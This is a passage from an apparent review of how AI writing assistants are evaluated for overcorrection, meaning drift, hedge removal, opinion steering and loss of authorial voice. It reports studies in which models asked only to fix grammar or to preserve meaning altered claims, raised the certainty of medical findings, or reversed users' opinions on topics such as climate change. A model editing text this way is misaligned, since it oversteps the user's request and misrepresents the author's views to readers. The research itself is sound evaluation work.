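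Even so, F0.5 doesn't set a limit on overcorrection. With only two unnecessary edits, B would have scored 0.78 and beaten A, because finding four more errors outweighs them. With three, B would have lost narrowly. The score also doesn't show whether B's precision is low because of incompetence or overstepping. Fifteen failed attempts at real errors would give the same precision as fifteen rewrites of good sentences.

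### Separating bad corrections from unnecessary ones

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEME2.0*, split false positives to make this distinction. Their method aligns the original, the system's output and all the references at once, and cuts them into corresponding chunks. If the reference also changed the chunk, the system was right to make a change but made the wrong one, and the edit is a necessary false positive (FPne). If the reference left the chunk alone, the edit is an unnecessary false positive (FPun). Four scores follow from this:

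| Score | Formula | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit-correction | TP / (TP + FPne + FN) | 5/10 | 9/10 |
| Wrong-correction | FPne / (TP + FPne + FN) | 0/10 | 1/10 |
| Under-correction | FN / (TP + FPne + FN) | 5/10 | 0/10 |
| Over-correction | FPun / (TP + FPne + FPun) | 1/6 | 14/24 |

A false negative is an error that the system left unchanged, so B's failed attempt no longer also counts as a miss. The first three scores describe what happened to the real errors. The over-correction score is the share of the system's edits that changed correct text, 17% for A and 58% for B, which is close to what someone needs to know to judge whether a system stayed in scope.

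The problem arises when Ye and colleagues combine the four scores into one number. They reverse the three scores for which lower is better, then take a weighted sum. They chose the weights to match human rankings of correction systems as closely as possible. For scoring a whole collection of texts at once, the weights are 0.45 for hit-correction, 0.35 for wrong-correction, 0.15 for under-correction, and only 0.05 for over-correction. Editor B then scores 0.89 and Editor A 0.69, which reverses their F0.5 ranking. Over-correction would need a weight of about 0.36, with the others reduced in proportion, for A to tie with B. A second set of weights, for averaging scores sentence by sentence, raises over-correction to 0.20, but with these weights B still scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.69.

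Ye and colleagues tested each score separately against human rankings of the systems from the 2014 competition. Avoiding overcorrection correlated only weakly with a system's rank (between 0.07 and 0.28), and the correlation turned negative when they averaged the scores by sentence. These results don't show that overcorrection is unimportant, because a high score can reflect inactivity as much as good judgment. The easiest way to avoid overcorrecting is to change almost nothing. One of the systems was right in 72% of its replacements but fixed under 3% of the errors that needed one. The weights are also a poor guide to how much each kind of mistake matters, since avoiding wrong corrections received a weight of 0.35 despite its negative correlation with rank.

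The judges were also comparing sentences they hadn't written. They lose nothing when an edit smoothly rewords a correct phrase, but the author may have chosen that phrase with care. When an assistant has a narrow request, it makes sense to report over-correction separately and decide in advance how much of it is acceptable.

Even that score treats all unnecessary edits alike unless the edits are weighted. Ye and colleagues offer a version that weights each edit by its effect on a computed similarity to the reference. In one of their examples, a writer asks whether people with a genetic disease should disclose "this result" to "our relatives". The system changed these to "the results" and "their relatives". The first edit is harmless, but the second changes whose relatives the sentence is about, yet the two received nearly the same weight (0.019 and 0.021).

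### Edit rate on text without errors

A more direct test is to give the assistant a text that needs no corrections, so that every edit is an overcorrection. The edit rate, which is the number of edits per fixed length of text, then measures how much the assistant overcorrects. Precision and recall don't help here, because precision is zero whether the assistant makes one edit or fifty, and recall is undefined when there are no errors to correct.

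Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLFEC*, measured unnecessary edits in Chinese professional writing about current affairs, finance, law and medicine. They took checked texts, added language errors, factual errors or both to some, and left the rest clean. They then had several models proofread the texts using different methods. When DeepSeek-V3.2 searched for evidence and then corrected language and facts in a single pass, it made 1.094 edits per 100 characters of clean text. An agent built on the same model, which listed its intended checks before editing, made 0.391. For a paragraph of average length in the dataset, that is a fall from about five unnecessary edits to about two.

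The 64% reduction is real, but it somewhat overstates the agent's benefit. With a plain prompt and no search, the same model made only 0.46 edits per 100 characters, so most of what the agent removed was overcorrection that the search method had added. The agent also didn't help every model. Compared with a plain prompt, it raised Qwen3-235B's rate from 0.34 to 0.87 and lowered GLM-4.7's from 0.33 to 0.15.

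Texts considered error-free may still contain a few errors. Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products on published professional texts, checked the results by hand, and confirmed an average of about 4 errors per 10,000 characters, or 0.04 per 100. Even if the clean texts had a similar error rate, those errors would account for very little of the editing.

An assistant can reach an edit rate of zero by returning every text unchanged, so the rate means little without recall on texts that do contain errors. On those texts, the edit rate can also mislead, because a model can make as many edits as the reference and still get most of them wrong. In a pipeline that corrected language first and facts second, the small model Qwen3-4B matched the reference rate of 0.72 edits per 100 characters on paragraphs with both kinds of error, but only 40% of its edits were right.

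Precision also depends on how many errors a text contains, so a figure measured on one kind of writing can mislead when applied to another. An assistant that fixes every error and makes one unnecessary edit per 100 words has a precision of 91% on a learner's essay with ten errors per 100 words, but only 50% on a careful manuscript with one error per 100 words. Most test sets for English consist of learners' writing, so an experienced writer should expect a larger share of unwanted edits than the published precision suggests.

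### Good edits that the reference lacks

All the scores that use a reference count a good correction as an error if the annotator didn't think of it. *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learner's phrase, "a day habit", which the reference corrects to "a daily habit". A system that writes "an everyday habit" gets no credit, and its edit is counted as a false positive, though few readers would object to it.

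Most test sets have only one or two references per sentence. Zhan and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend, who estimated that even short sentences have more than 1,000 valid corrections on average, so adding a few more references will not cover them all. Choshen and Abend also argued that the shortage of references biases systems as well as scores, because a system can score higher by leaving an error alone than by correcting it in a way the references don't include.

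The formula for F0.5 shows how strong this incentive is. The score equals five times the number of matching edits, divided by the sum of the number of reference corrections and four times the total number of edits. Each additional edit adds 4 to the denominator, and adds 5 to the numerator only if it matches. On average, an edit therefore raises the score only if its chance of matching a reference correction is more than 0.8 times the current score. Editor A's score is 0.74, so its threshold is 59%. If an error has three equally good repairs and the reference contains only one, A's repair has a one-in-three chance of matching, so A would score higher on average by leaving the error uncorrected.

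In copy editing, a bias toward leaving text alone is sometimes useful. Some errors have several possible repairs because the author's meaning is unclear, and those call for an author query anyway. But "a day habit" isn't one of them, and an assistant that learned to skip it would be a worse proofreader.

Incomplete references also inflate overcorrection scores. Most of Llama's unrequested changes in the spacing task fixed real errors that the annotators had missed, and scoring against the original annotations would have counted many of them as unnecessary edits to text that was already correct. Reading a sample of the edits is worthwhile before blaming a system for a high overcorrection score.

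### Minimal or fluent references

Adding references raises the question of what annotators should aim for. In *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (2016), Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues argued that the field had chosen the wrong goal. The field's test data came from annotators who marked individual errors and assigned each a type, which encouraged small repairs that could leave a sentence grammatical but still odd to a native speaker. Sakaguchi and colleagues proposed having people rewrite whole sentences without labeling errors, and wanted systems to produce "text that has native fluency".

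*JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) provides a test set of fluency corrections. On the accompanying poster, Napoles and colleagues worried that the field was "optimizing to CoNLL-14 and minimal edits".

The choice of reference can determine which system scores higher. For the learner's earlier sentence about watching movies to relieve stress, the minimal correction makes three edits and ends with "it makes my stress go away". The fluent correction makes the first of those edits and replaces the last phrase with "it helps me unwind". If we count that replacement as one edit, the fluent version has an F0.5 of 0.45 when scored against the minimal one, and the minimal version has an F0.5 of 0.36 when scored against the fluent one. Each correction would suit some users, but a system that produced it would score poorly if the other were the reference.

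Researchers often score fluent corrections with GLEU, which compares short sequences of words instead of edits. It gives credit for sequences in the output that match the reference and subtracts for sequences kept from the original that the reference changed. An uncorrected error therefore lowers the score twice, through the missing match and the deduction. An unnecessary change to correct text loses the match but incurs no deduction. Other things being equal, GLEU penalizes missed corrections more than overcorrection, while F0.5 does the opposite.

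There is good evidence that readers like fluent corrections. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluator for Grammatical Error Correction* (Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi, 2024) compared automatic scores with human judgments of 12 systems, then added two sets of fluent corrections, one written by people and one by GPT-3.5. With the 12 systems alone, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.79 for M2 and 0.70 for ERRANT. With the fluent corrections included, it fell to −0.24 and −0.50. When GPT-4 was asked to judge the corrected sentences with attention to fluency, its correlation stayed above 0.97 in both cases.

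The negative figures overstate the failure, because two unusual entries among 14 can shift this kind of correlation substantially. Correlations based only on rank order fell to 0.16 and 0.05, so the older scores had become nearly useless for predicting the judges' preferences, but they didn't reliably predict the opposite. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that people give weight to fluency when they compare high-quality corrections.

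That finding supports using fluent references when the goal is to produce the sentence readers would like best, but it is weak evidence of whether the writer wanted the change. If the user asked the assistant to fix typos, a fluent rewrite should get a low score. The 2016 argument is much stronger for a learner who needs a natural-sounding job application than for a novelist checking a final draft. A test should use references written to the same instruction the user gives the assistant, and it should not treat agreement with readers' preferences as proof that a score measures whether edits stay within scope.

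### Crediting edits that nobody listed

Two recent methods try to recognize good edits that are missing from the reference. JELV (Judge of Edit-Level Validity) inserts each false positive on its own into an otherwise corrected sentence. The judge then checks whether the edit is grammatical, preserves or clarifies the meaning, and makes the sentence more fluent. In the earlier example, "everyday habit" passes, but a system's addition of "and thus" later in the sentence does not.

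Zhan and colleagues built a test set of 2,797 such pairs. A chain of three language models, each reviewing the previous one's judgment, agreed with the human labels 91% of the time. A smaller model trained on the chain's judgments was 79% accurate overall, and 85% of the edits it accepted were valid. The scoring method counts a false positive as a true positive if the smaller model accepts the edit. It can then penalize the remaining overcorrections separately, and it adds a score for the sentence's fluency. The resulting scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with human rankings of the systems on the main test, whether or not it included fluent corrections.

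The third criterion is a problem, however, when the user has made a narrow request. An edit to text that was already correct can pass all three checks, and JELV then counts an overcorrection as a success. If the judge accepted 8 of Editor B's 14 unnecessary edits and rejected Editor A's only unnecessary edit, B's F0.5 would rise from 0.42 to 0.75, slightly ahead of A's, with no change to B's work. An evaluator could fix this fairly easily by applying the judge only where the reference also made a correction and dropping the requirement for better fluency. This would still give credit for "everyday habit" but not for polishing a correct sentence.

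UOT-ERRANT gives partial credit to edits that resemble those in the reference. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation*, use a language model to turn a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They compute the vector for the fully corrected sentence, undo one edit, and compute it again. The difference between the two vectors represents that edit. The length of this difference measures how much the edit changes the sentence, and edits with similar effects have similar vectors.

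The program next gives each system edit and reference edit a weight equal to the length of its vector. It then moves weight from system edits to reference edits, with a higher penalty for moving it between dissimilar edits. Because the transport is "unbalanced" (the U in the name), the program can leave some weight on either side unmatched. The weight it moves counts as true positives, unmatched weight on system edits as false positives, and unmatched weight on reference edits as false negatives. The program then computes precision, recall and F0.5 with the usual formulas.

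In one example, a learner wrote that a child "may suffer the pain in the entire life". The reference correction was "may suffer their entire life", and a system produced "may suffer pain throughout their life". Exact matching gives the system no credit for this phrase. UOT-ERRANT gives it some credit, since both versions introduce "their" and shorten the same stretch of text. The system's version is arguably closer to the learner's meaning than the reference, because it keeps the word "pain".

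When Goto and colleagues included fluent corrections and used fluent references by non-experts, the method's rank correlation with human judgments was 0.85, compared with 0.51 for ordinary ERRANT. It did less well on Wikipedia text by native speakers, where 32% of edits involved punctuation, compared with 6% in the learners' writing. Punctuation edits have short vectors, so the method gives them little weight. It might give almost none to the comma in the supplier's contract discussed earlier, even though that comma changes which parts the supplier must replace.

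### Which scores catch scope creep

The table shows what happens when an assistant asked to correct errors also rewords a correct phrase, and the new wording reads well.

| Measure | Effect of the unrequested rewording |
|---|---|
| M2 with minimal references | Lowers the score, but several nearby edits may count as one |
| ERRANT's F0.5 with minimal references | Lowers the score |
| ERRANT or GLEU with fluent references | Can raise the score if the reference rewords the phrase in the same way |
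| CLEME2.0's over-correction score | Reports the edit directly as overcorrection |
| CLEME2.0's combined score, whole-collection weights | Hardly changes |
| Edit rate on error-free text | Rises with every edit |
| JELV's full method | Can count the edit as correct and add credit for fluency |
| UOT-ERRANT | Usually lowers the score, by more if the edit changes the meaning; may give credit if the edit resembles one in the reference |
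| GPT-4 judging fluency | Probably raises the score |

The best combination for scoring a copy-editing assistant is CLEME2.0's over-correction score with minimal references, recall on the same texts, and the edit rate on clean writing like what users will submit. The over-correction score and edit rate detect overreach, and recall keeps an assistant from scoring well by making no edits.

In normal use, all of these metrics miss some kinds of scope creep. M2 and ERRANT compare one sentence with its corrected version, so an evaluator has to check separately for moved paragraphs and new sentences. Unnecessary edits can also accumulate over several rounds. If an assistant makes two in each of five rounds, comparing each version with the previous one never shows more than two at a time, but comparing the last version with the author's original can show all ten.

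An exact-match score also doesn't measure how much damage an edit does. In the essay on self-driving cars, deleting "perhaps" and replacing "lingering" with "persistent" would each count as one false positive. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to measure how much each edit changed the student's claims.

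## How editing changes what a text says

Meaning drift is a change in a text's claims, certainty or stance that the author did not request. *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (2025), which compares 17 models, treats preserving meaning and keeping edits small as separate criteria. Researchers use several automatic measures of drift, all of which miss changes a careful reader would catch.

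### Measuring meaning drift

The most common measure uses embeddings, the kind of vectors that UOT-ERRANT computes for sentences. The distance between the vectors for the original and the edited text estimates how much the content has changed. This takes little compute and works on whole essays. But the vector for a 500-word essay reflects everything in it, and a sentence shares its subject and nearly all its words with its negation, so deleting a "not" may barely change the vector. Making the style more formal can change it more, even if every claim stays the same.

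Vocabulary divergence compares how often each word appears in the two versions. Abdulhai and colleagues use a standard formula, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

- JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p is a word's share of the original text, q is its share of the edited text, m is the average of p and q, and the sums run over all the words. The result is 0 if both versions use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common. Word order has no effect, so "The benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks" and "The drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" have a divergence of 0. Deleting the only "not" from a 500-word essay gives a divergence of about 0.001.

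Two-way entailment is an automated check of whether the old and new versions of a sentence imply each other. A program runs a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, once in each direction. An example in *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) shows why both directions matter. A passage reports that a mineral holds "roughly 1.5 percent" water, and an editor changes "roughly" to "exactly". The new sentence implies the old one, so a check in that direction alone would pass the edit. The old sentence does not imply the new one, because a true value of 1.49 percent would fit "roughly 1.5 percent" but not "exactly 1.5 percent".

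Entailment is the closest of these measures to what an author cares about, but it works best on single sentences. In a rewritten essay, a program must first match the new sentences to the old ones. Entailment also misses changes of emphasis, and the models that judge it make mistakes, sometimes accepting a claim that has clearly changed.

A stance classifier estimates whether a text supports or opposes something, such as gun control. It can detect a reversed conclusion that an embedding would miss. However, somebody has to choose the topic in advance, and the classifier gives no information about claims unrelated to that topic.

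The table shows how a single edit to a long text should affect each measure if the entailment model and the classifier work well.

| Edit | Embedding distance | Vocabulary divergence | Two-way entailment | Stance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting "not" from the main claim | Small | Tiny | Fails | Reverses |
| Swapping "benefits" and "drawbacks" | Small | Zero | Fails | May reverse |
| Changing "may" to "will" | Small | Tiny | Fails in one direction | May become stronger |
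| Changing "effective but expensive" to "expensive but effective" | Small | Zero | Passes | May change |
| Paraphrasing a paragraph accurately | Small to moderate | Large | Passes | Hardly changes |

### An experiment with student essays

Abdulhai and colleagues based their best-known results on embeddings and vocabulary. They used the collection of 86 student essays that contains the self-driving-car sentence discussed earlier. Each student had written a draft arguing for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised the draft. The students did this before ChatGPT was released, so their revisions show what people did without a chatbot's help.

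The researchers gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five different instructions. They tried each instruction with and without the expert's comments, then compared the models' versions with the students' own revisions.

The students' revisions moved the essays a short way in various directions on a map of the embeddings. The models' general revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into an area where no student's essay had been. GPT-5 mini caused the largest shifts and Claude Haiku the smallest. The models also changed the vocabulary more than the students did. The students' revisions mostly had a divergence of 0.2 to 0.3 from their first drafts, while Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476 and many of GPT-5 mini's were above 0.7.

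The researchers also read the essays and found that the models tended to move arguments toward support for self-driving cars. The paper's abstract concludes that models significantly alter meaning even when asked only for grammar edits, and one caption makes a similar point about minimal edits.

The wording of the prompts, which the appendix gives in full, weakens both claims:

| Name in the study | What the prompt asked for |
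|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay." |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar." |
| Completion | Finish an essay from what the prompt describes as its first paragraph |
| Expansion | Expand on the draft's ideas "with more detail and depth" |

The paper's main text describes the minimal condition as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt asks for a rewrite. A model that replaced every sentence with another of the same length would have followed it exactly. The results look like those of a rewrite, too. With the expert's comments attached, the embedding shifts under the minimal prompt were about as large as those under the expansion prompt:

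| Prompt, with comments | Claude Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.225 | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| Expansion | 0.199 | 0.354 | 0.383 |

Claude Haiku's vocabulary also changed more under the minimal prompt than under the general one (0.570 versus 0.476). These figures are good evidence that the word "rewrite" leads to rewriting, but they don't show what happens when a user asks for minimal edits.

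The grammar prompt is a fairer test, and it had much smaller effects. When the models received only the essay and the request, the shifts were 0.010 for Claude Haiku, 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. With the expert's comments attached, the shift rose to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini, about three times as much. (These figures come from a different embedding model, so they are not comparable with those in the table.)

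The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model that received them with a request to fix the grammar had conflicting signals about what the user wanted, and it seems to have acted on both. A careful editor would have followed the explicit request and left the comments for the student. This failure still differs from changing an essay's argument when the user has supplied only the essay.

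### What the grammar edits did

The appendix also includes several full essays, and GPT-5 mini's grammar edits to them go well beyond grammar. One student, who opposed self-driving cars, ended by predicting that they "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". The edited version says only that they are "likely" to be a hindrance "in the near term". The model also added a recommendation to continue "cautious, well-regulated testing", although the student had argued that the time and energy would be better spent on ordinary cars and on educating drivers. These changes make the essay sound more balanced, and together they turn the student's rejection of self-driving cars into advice to proceed carefully.

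In another essay, a supporter of the cars predicted that traffic incidents "could eventually cease". GPT-5 mini weakened this prediction to a substantial fall in the number and severity of crashes. It also added a list of reasons people distrust the technology, including hacking and the loss of driving jobs.

The paper doesn't specify whether the model had the expert's comments when it made these edits. When revising the second essay, the student also added a passage on why some drivers fear the cars, so the student and the model were probably responding to the same comment. If so, the model's additions are further evidence of what happens when comments accompany a grammar request.

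The students' revisions are also an awkward standard for judging a copy edit, because nobody had asked them to fix only grammar. One student's first draft opened with a story about a car accident, then weighed the arguments on both sides and ended up wary of the cars. In revision, the student added a thesis that society should not popularize them and new arguments about lost jobs and inattention. This changed the argument more than many of the models' edits did, but it left most of the original sentences intact, so it would affect an embedding or a word count less than a thorough rewording would. It also isn't meaning drift, because the student chose to make the change.

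The expansion edit of the same essay shows the opposite problem. In the student's draft, friends of a roommate crash on their way to a birthday celebration, where the student is waiting. GPT-5 mini has the student recall "how ordinary that trip felt", which puts the student in the car. The prompt allowed new detail, but not a false memory. A measure of average distance can't distinguish that sentence from the harmless additions around it.

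Several of the paper's findings hold despite these objections. Models that receive an open request to revise or rewrite an essay replace far more of its vocabulary than students do, and their versions become more alike. It is less certain how much of the shared direction reflects changed opinions and how much reflects a shared formal style, because embeddings respond to both. The examples also prove that a model asked to fix grammar can alter claims, but the experiment did not measure how often this happens. An average shift of about 0.01 could mean that the models barely changed the arguments, or that they left most essays alone and reversed a claim in a few. To find out, someone would have to run the grammar prompt without comments and check the claims one by one.

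### Other tests of grammar requests

Some evidence suggests that a plain proofreading request keeps most changes small. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT corrected typos and grammar in peer reviews of scientific papers. A statistical method then estimated how much of the text AI had substantially modified. The estimate rose only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. However, the models were older. The method also looks for text that a model has largely generated, so it would probably miss a reversed recommendation in an otherwise untouched review.

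The picture is less favorable for learners' writing. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) compares experts' minimal corrections with corrections by GPT-4o mini, which the researchers asked to correct the grammar without limiting its edits. Citing Zhan and colleagues, they say that models prompted this way routinely overcorrect, mixing necessary fixes with stylistic preferences. The two accounts are compatible because a text can still look human-written overall after many small stylistic changes, and overcorrection need not change its meaning.

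Another approach is to use a model as the reader and test whether an edit changes its conclusion. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) describes a test of 11 models that judge whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supports a claim. The researchers rewrote the claims in five everyday ways, including correcting grammar and improving fluency. The rewrites shifted the models' estimates of how likely the claims were to be supported in a consistent direction. Either the rewriting altered the claims or the models responded to wording they should have ignored, and scientists whose work goes through automated review have reason to worry about both.

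### Hedges in scientific and medical writing

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of changes in certainty. Five models had to paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They also had to rewrite the findings as newspaper reporting and the X-ray sentences in plain language for patients.

Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared the certainty of each original with that of the new version, without being told which was which. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers chose this method after finding that older programs, which score one text at a time, did not reliably detect shifts in certainty. Those programs gave nearly every text a high score, so their scores barely separated fairly confident claims from very confident ones.

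Paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings, depending on the model. Rewriting them as news changed the certainty of up to 75%. For the X-ray sentences, the range was 12.5% to 38.3% across both tasks. Most of the models made claims more certain about one and a half to two times as often as they made them less certain. For example, one X-ray report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease.

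Hedged sentences have more room to gain certainty than to lose it, which could explain some of the imbalance. But the models also weakened confident sentences less often than they strengthened tentative ones. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B, which raised and lowered certainty about equally often in the scientific sentences, and Llama lowered it more often in the medical ones. Larger models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 distorted fewer news rewrites than Claude Haiku 4.5 (56% compared with 75%), but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

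The direction of the shifts is better supported than the percentages. Belem and colleagues count even a slight difference as distortion, and when 129 people judged 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, matched the average human judgment somewhat better than a typical individual did, but that is a low standard given how little people agreed. Random errors by the judge would inflate the total, but they should not favor upward shifts over downward ones, since it wasn't told which text was the original.

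Paraphrasing also replaces much more wording than copy editing does, so a proofreader should not be expected to distort half of a paper's findings. The study is more useful for showing which errors to look for. If an assistant has reworded a sentence containing "may", "suggests" or "possibly", the author should check that sentence first.

Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Belem and colleagues had the models paraphrase their own output up to five times and compared each version with the original. For the scientific findings, most of the damage occurred in the first round. For the X-ray sentences, it built up over successive rounds, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. The X-ray reports contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, so more remained that could be lost after the first round.

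*SciZoom* (2026) compares abstracts from machine learning conferences before and after language models came into wide use. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while the rate of assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" barely changed. AI editing could have caused the fall, but so could changes in what researchers study or in how confidently they choose to write. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it has no record of which abstracts a model edited.

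Counting hedges also fails to detect when a hedge moves from one claim to another. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) notes that researchers in this area study which proposition an expression of uncertainty applies to, as well as whether one is present. Suppose an author writes, "The drug may reduce pain, which improves sleep," and an assistant changes it to, "The drug reduces pain, which may improve sleep." Both versions contain one "may", but the author was unsure whether the drug reduces pain, and the new sentence presents that as a fact.

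### Opinions in social media posts

Editing can also strengthen, weaken or reverse an author's opinion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen). The models edited human-written Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They had standing instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning, and the request was to improve the post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version.

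To measure opinion, the researchers scored every post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of posts that people had labeled supportive, and separately averaged those of posts labeled opposed. A post's score depended on which average its embedding was closer to, and by how much. They combined the scores from five embedding models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The combined classifier put 87% of the human-written posts on the correct side.

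The shift is the edited post's score minus the original's. If editing only made every post more forceful, supporters' scores would rise and opponents' scores would fall, and these changes would roughly cancel out across a balanced sample. An average shift away from zero therefore means the model's edits favor one side. The model edited each post five times under each of three prompts, so the results were not independent. To account for this, the researchers estimated the average shift with a mixed-effects regression, which accounts for differences between posts, between prompts, and between supporters and opponents.

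Gemma 3 12B moved posts in favor of every topic except atheism, where it moved them against. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, although the shift was not statistically significant for a few model-topic pairs. In a second experiment, where the models turned short arguments into posts, there was also a shift in favor of gun control.

Tsirtsis and colleagues left posts that had changed sides out of their main analysis, reasoning that users would be unlikely to publish them. They counted these posts separately, and some of the rates are surprising. The table gives the rates for Gemma 3 12B and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model tested.

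| Topic | Gemma: against to in favor | Gemma: in favor to against | Luna: against to in favor | Luna: in favor to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

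Some edits clearly reversed the user's position. One user mocked alarm about melting ice and added the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". Ministral took the sarcasm literally and replaced the hashtag with "#ClimateAction". Llama 3.1 8B turned a post tagged "#AbortionIsMurder" into one tagged "#ProChoice".

Other scores are harder to interpret. One post quoted the biblical commandments against murder, adultery and theft. Ministral's version included an emoji and a blessing but dropped adultery, and the classifier scored it as more strongly opposed to atheism. Neither version mentions atheism, so the classifier seems to have responded to how religious the post sounded. The score also didn't show that a commandment was missing. A cheerful, polished style might raise scores on other topics in the same way. Random mistakes can't explain why Gemma's reversals on feminism were almost all in one direction,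 but a systematic response to tone could explain some of them. Human readers would need to check a sample.

The researchers also asked each model to write a statement about each topic and scored the statements. The models' own opinions correlated moderately (0.41) with the shifts they introduced when editing, accounting for only about a sixth of the variation. On atheism, however, the models wrote favorable statements but tended to make users' posts less favorable. Surveying a model's opinions is therefore a poor substitute for testing its edits.

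These results don't measure copy editing, such as correcting only the spelling. A request to make a post more engaging invites stronger language, and a model that expands a fragment into two or three full sentences has to add content. Reversing the opinion was still out of scope, because the instructions explicitly required preserving the meaning. In 2026, LinkedIn dropped an AI feature for improving posts that it had offered for more than two years, and launched a proofreader. The same test on a proofreader could produce quite different results.

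Even small shifts could matter if many people use the same model. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a network in which each person's opinion combines their starting view with the posts they read, some of which an AI has edited. In a simplified version where everyone uses the AI, the final shift in average opinion equals the AI's initial effect multiplied by (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − k)), where s is the weight people give to their starting view and k is the weight the AI gives to the opinion in the original post. If s is 0.2 and k is 0.9, the final shift is about 2.9 times the initial one. In simulations on a real map of Twitter connections, with 60% of users relying on Gemma, the shift was up to 8.9 times the initial effect. The multiplier was highest when people were easily influenced. It depends on the assumption that people absorb the edited opinions they read, which the researchers did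 not test on real users.

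## How editing changes an author's voice, and how to preserve it

An author's voice consists of the habits of wording, syntax and self-reference that mark a text as theirs. An edit can leave every claim in a text intact and still make it sound as if someone else wrote it. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) includes a story by someone going through a breakup, who wrote, "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying." When van Nuenen asked GPT-5.4 to improve the story, it returned "I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying," which makes the writer sound calmer.

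### Turning voice into numbers

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, and scholars have long used it to work out who wrote a disputed text. It relies heavily on function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which readers hardly notice. These words carry little content, so their frequency depends more on the writer's habits than on the subject. Contractions help show how informal a text is, and first-person pronouns show how present the narrator is. Sentence length, commas and dashes reflect some of the rhythm. Other measures record how varied the vocabulary is, which partly reflects how willing the writer is to repeat a word.

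In the sentence about crying, GPT-5.4 removed both contractions, added a comma and kept both first-person pronouns. Such counts mean little for one sentence, but across many texts they can distinguish writers. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) built style profiles of 400 people from their emails, blogs, news articles or forum posts. In 69 to 82% of cases, depending on the genre, another text by the same person was closer to that person's profile than to other people's.

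The counts miss much of what readers call voice. Shuffling a memoir's paragraphs or replacing a good joke with a flat remark of the same length would barely affect them. They also don't show whether a change was unwanted or a needed correction. For example, splitting a run-on sentence changes the average sentence length, although any proofreader would do it. As van Nuenen acknowledges, the markers are only stand-ins for voice, and it is unclear which changes readers notice.

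### What models do to personal stories

The main experiment in *Voice Under Revision* used 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from Reddit posts, oral histories and other sources. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revised every story under three prompts, which produced 2,700 rewrites. One prompt was to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another was to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", and the third was only to rewrite it.

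Van Nuenen compared 13 markers before and after editing. Under the ordinary improvement prompt, each marker moved in the same direction in all three models, and the plain request to rewrite had nearly the same effect. The table shows the average changes for six of the markers.

| Marker | Change when asked to improve | When also asked to preserve voice |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | −31% | Almost no change on average |
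| First-person pronouns | −9% | Effect only 10 to 15% smaller |
| Function words | −8% | Effect only 10 to 15% smaller |
| Word length | +8.5% | Effect about 55% smaller |
| Emotion words | +14% | Effect about 55% smaller |
| Vocabulary diversity | +53% | Still rose by 35% |

The improved stories also had about 13 commas each instead of 8, and the share with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

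Agreement on all 13 markers is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them measure nearly the same thing. A model that avoids repeating words will raise every measure of vocabulary diversity at once. But the models' edits also agreed on contractions, dashes and word length, where they could easily have differed.

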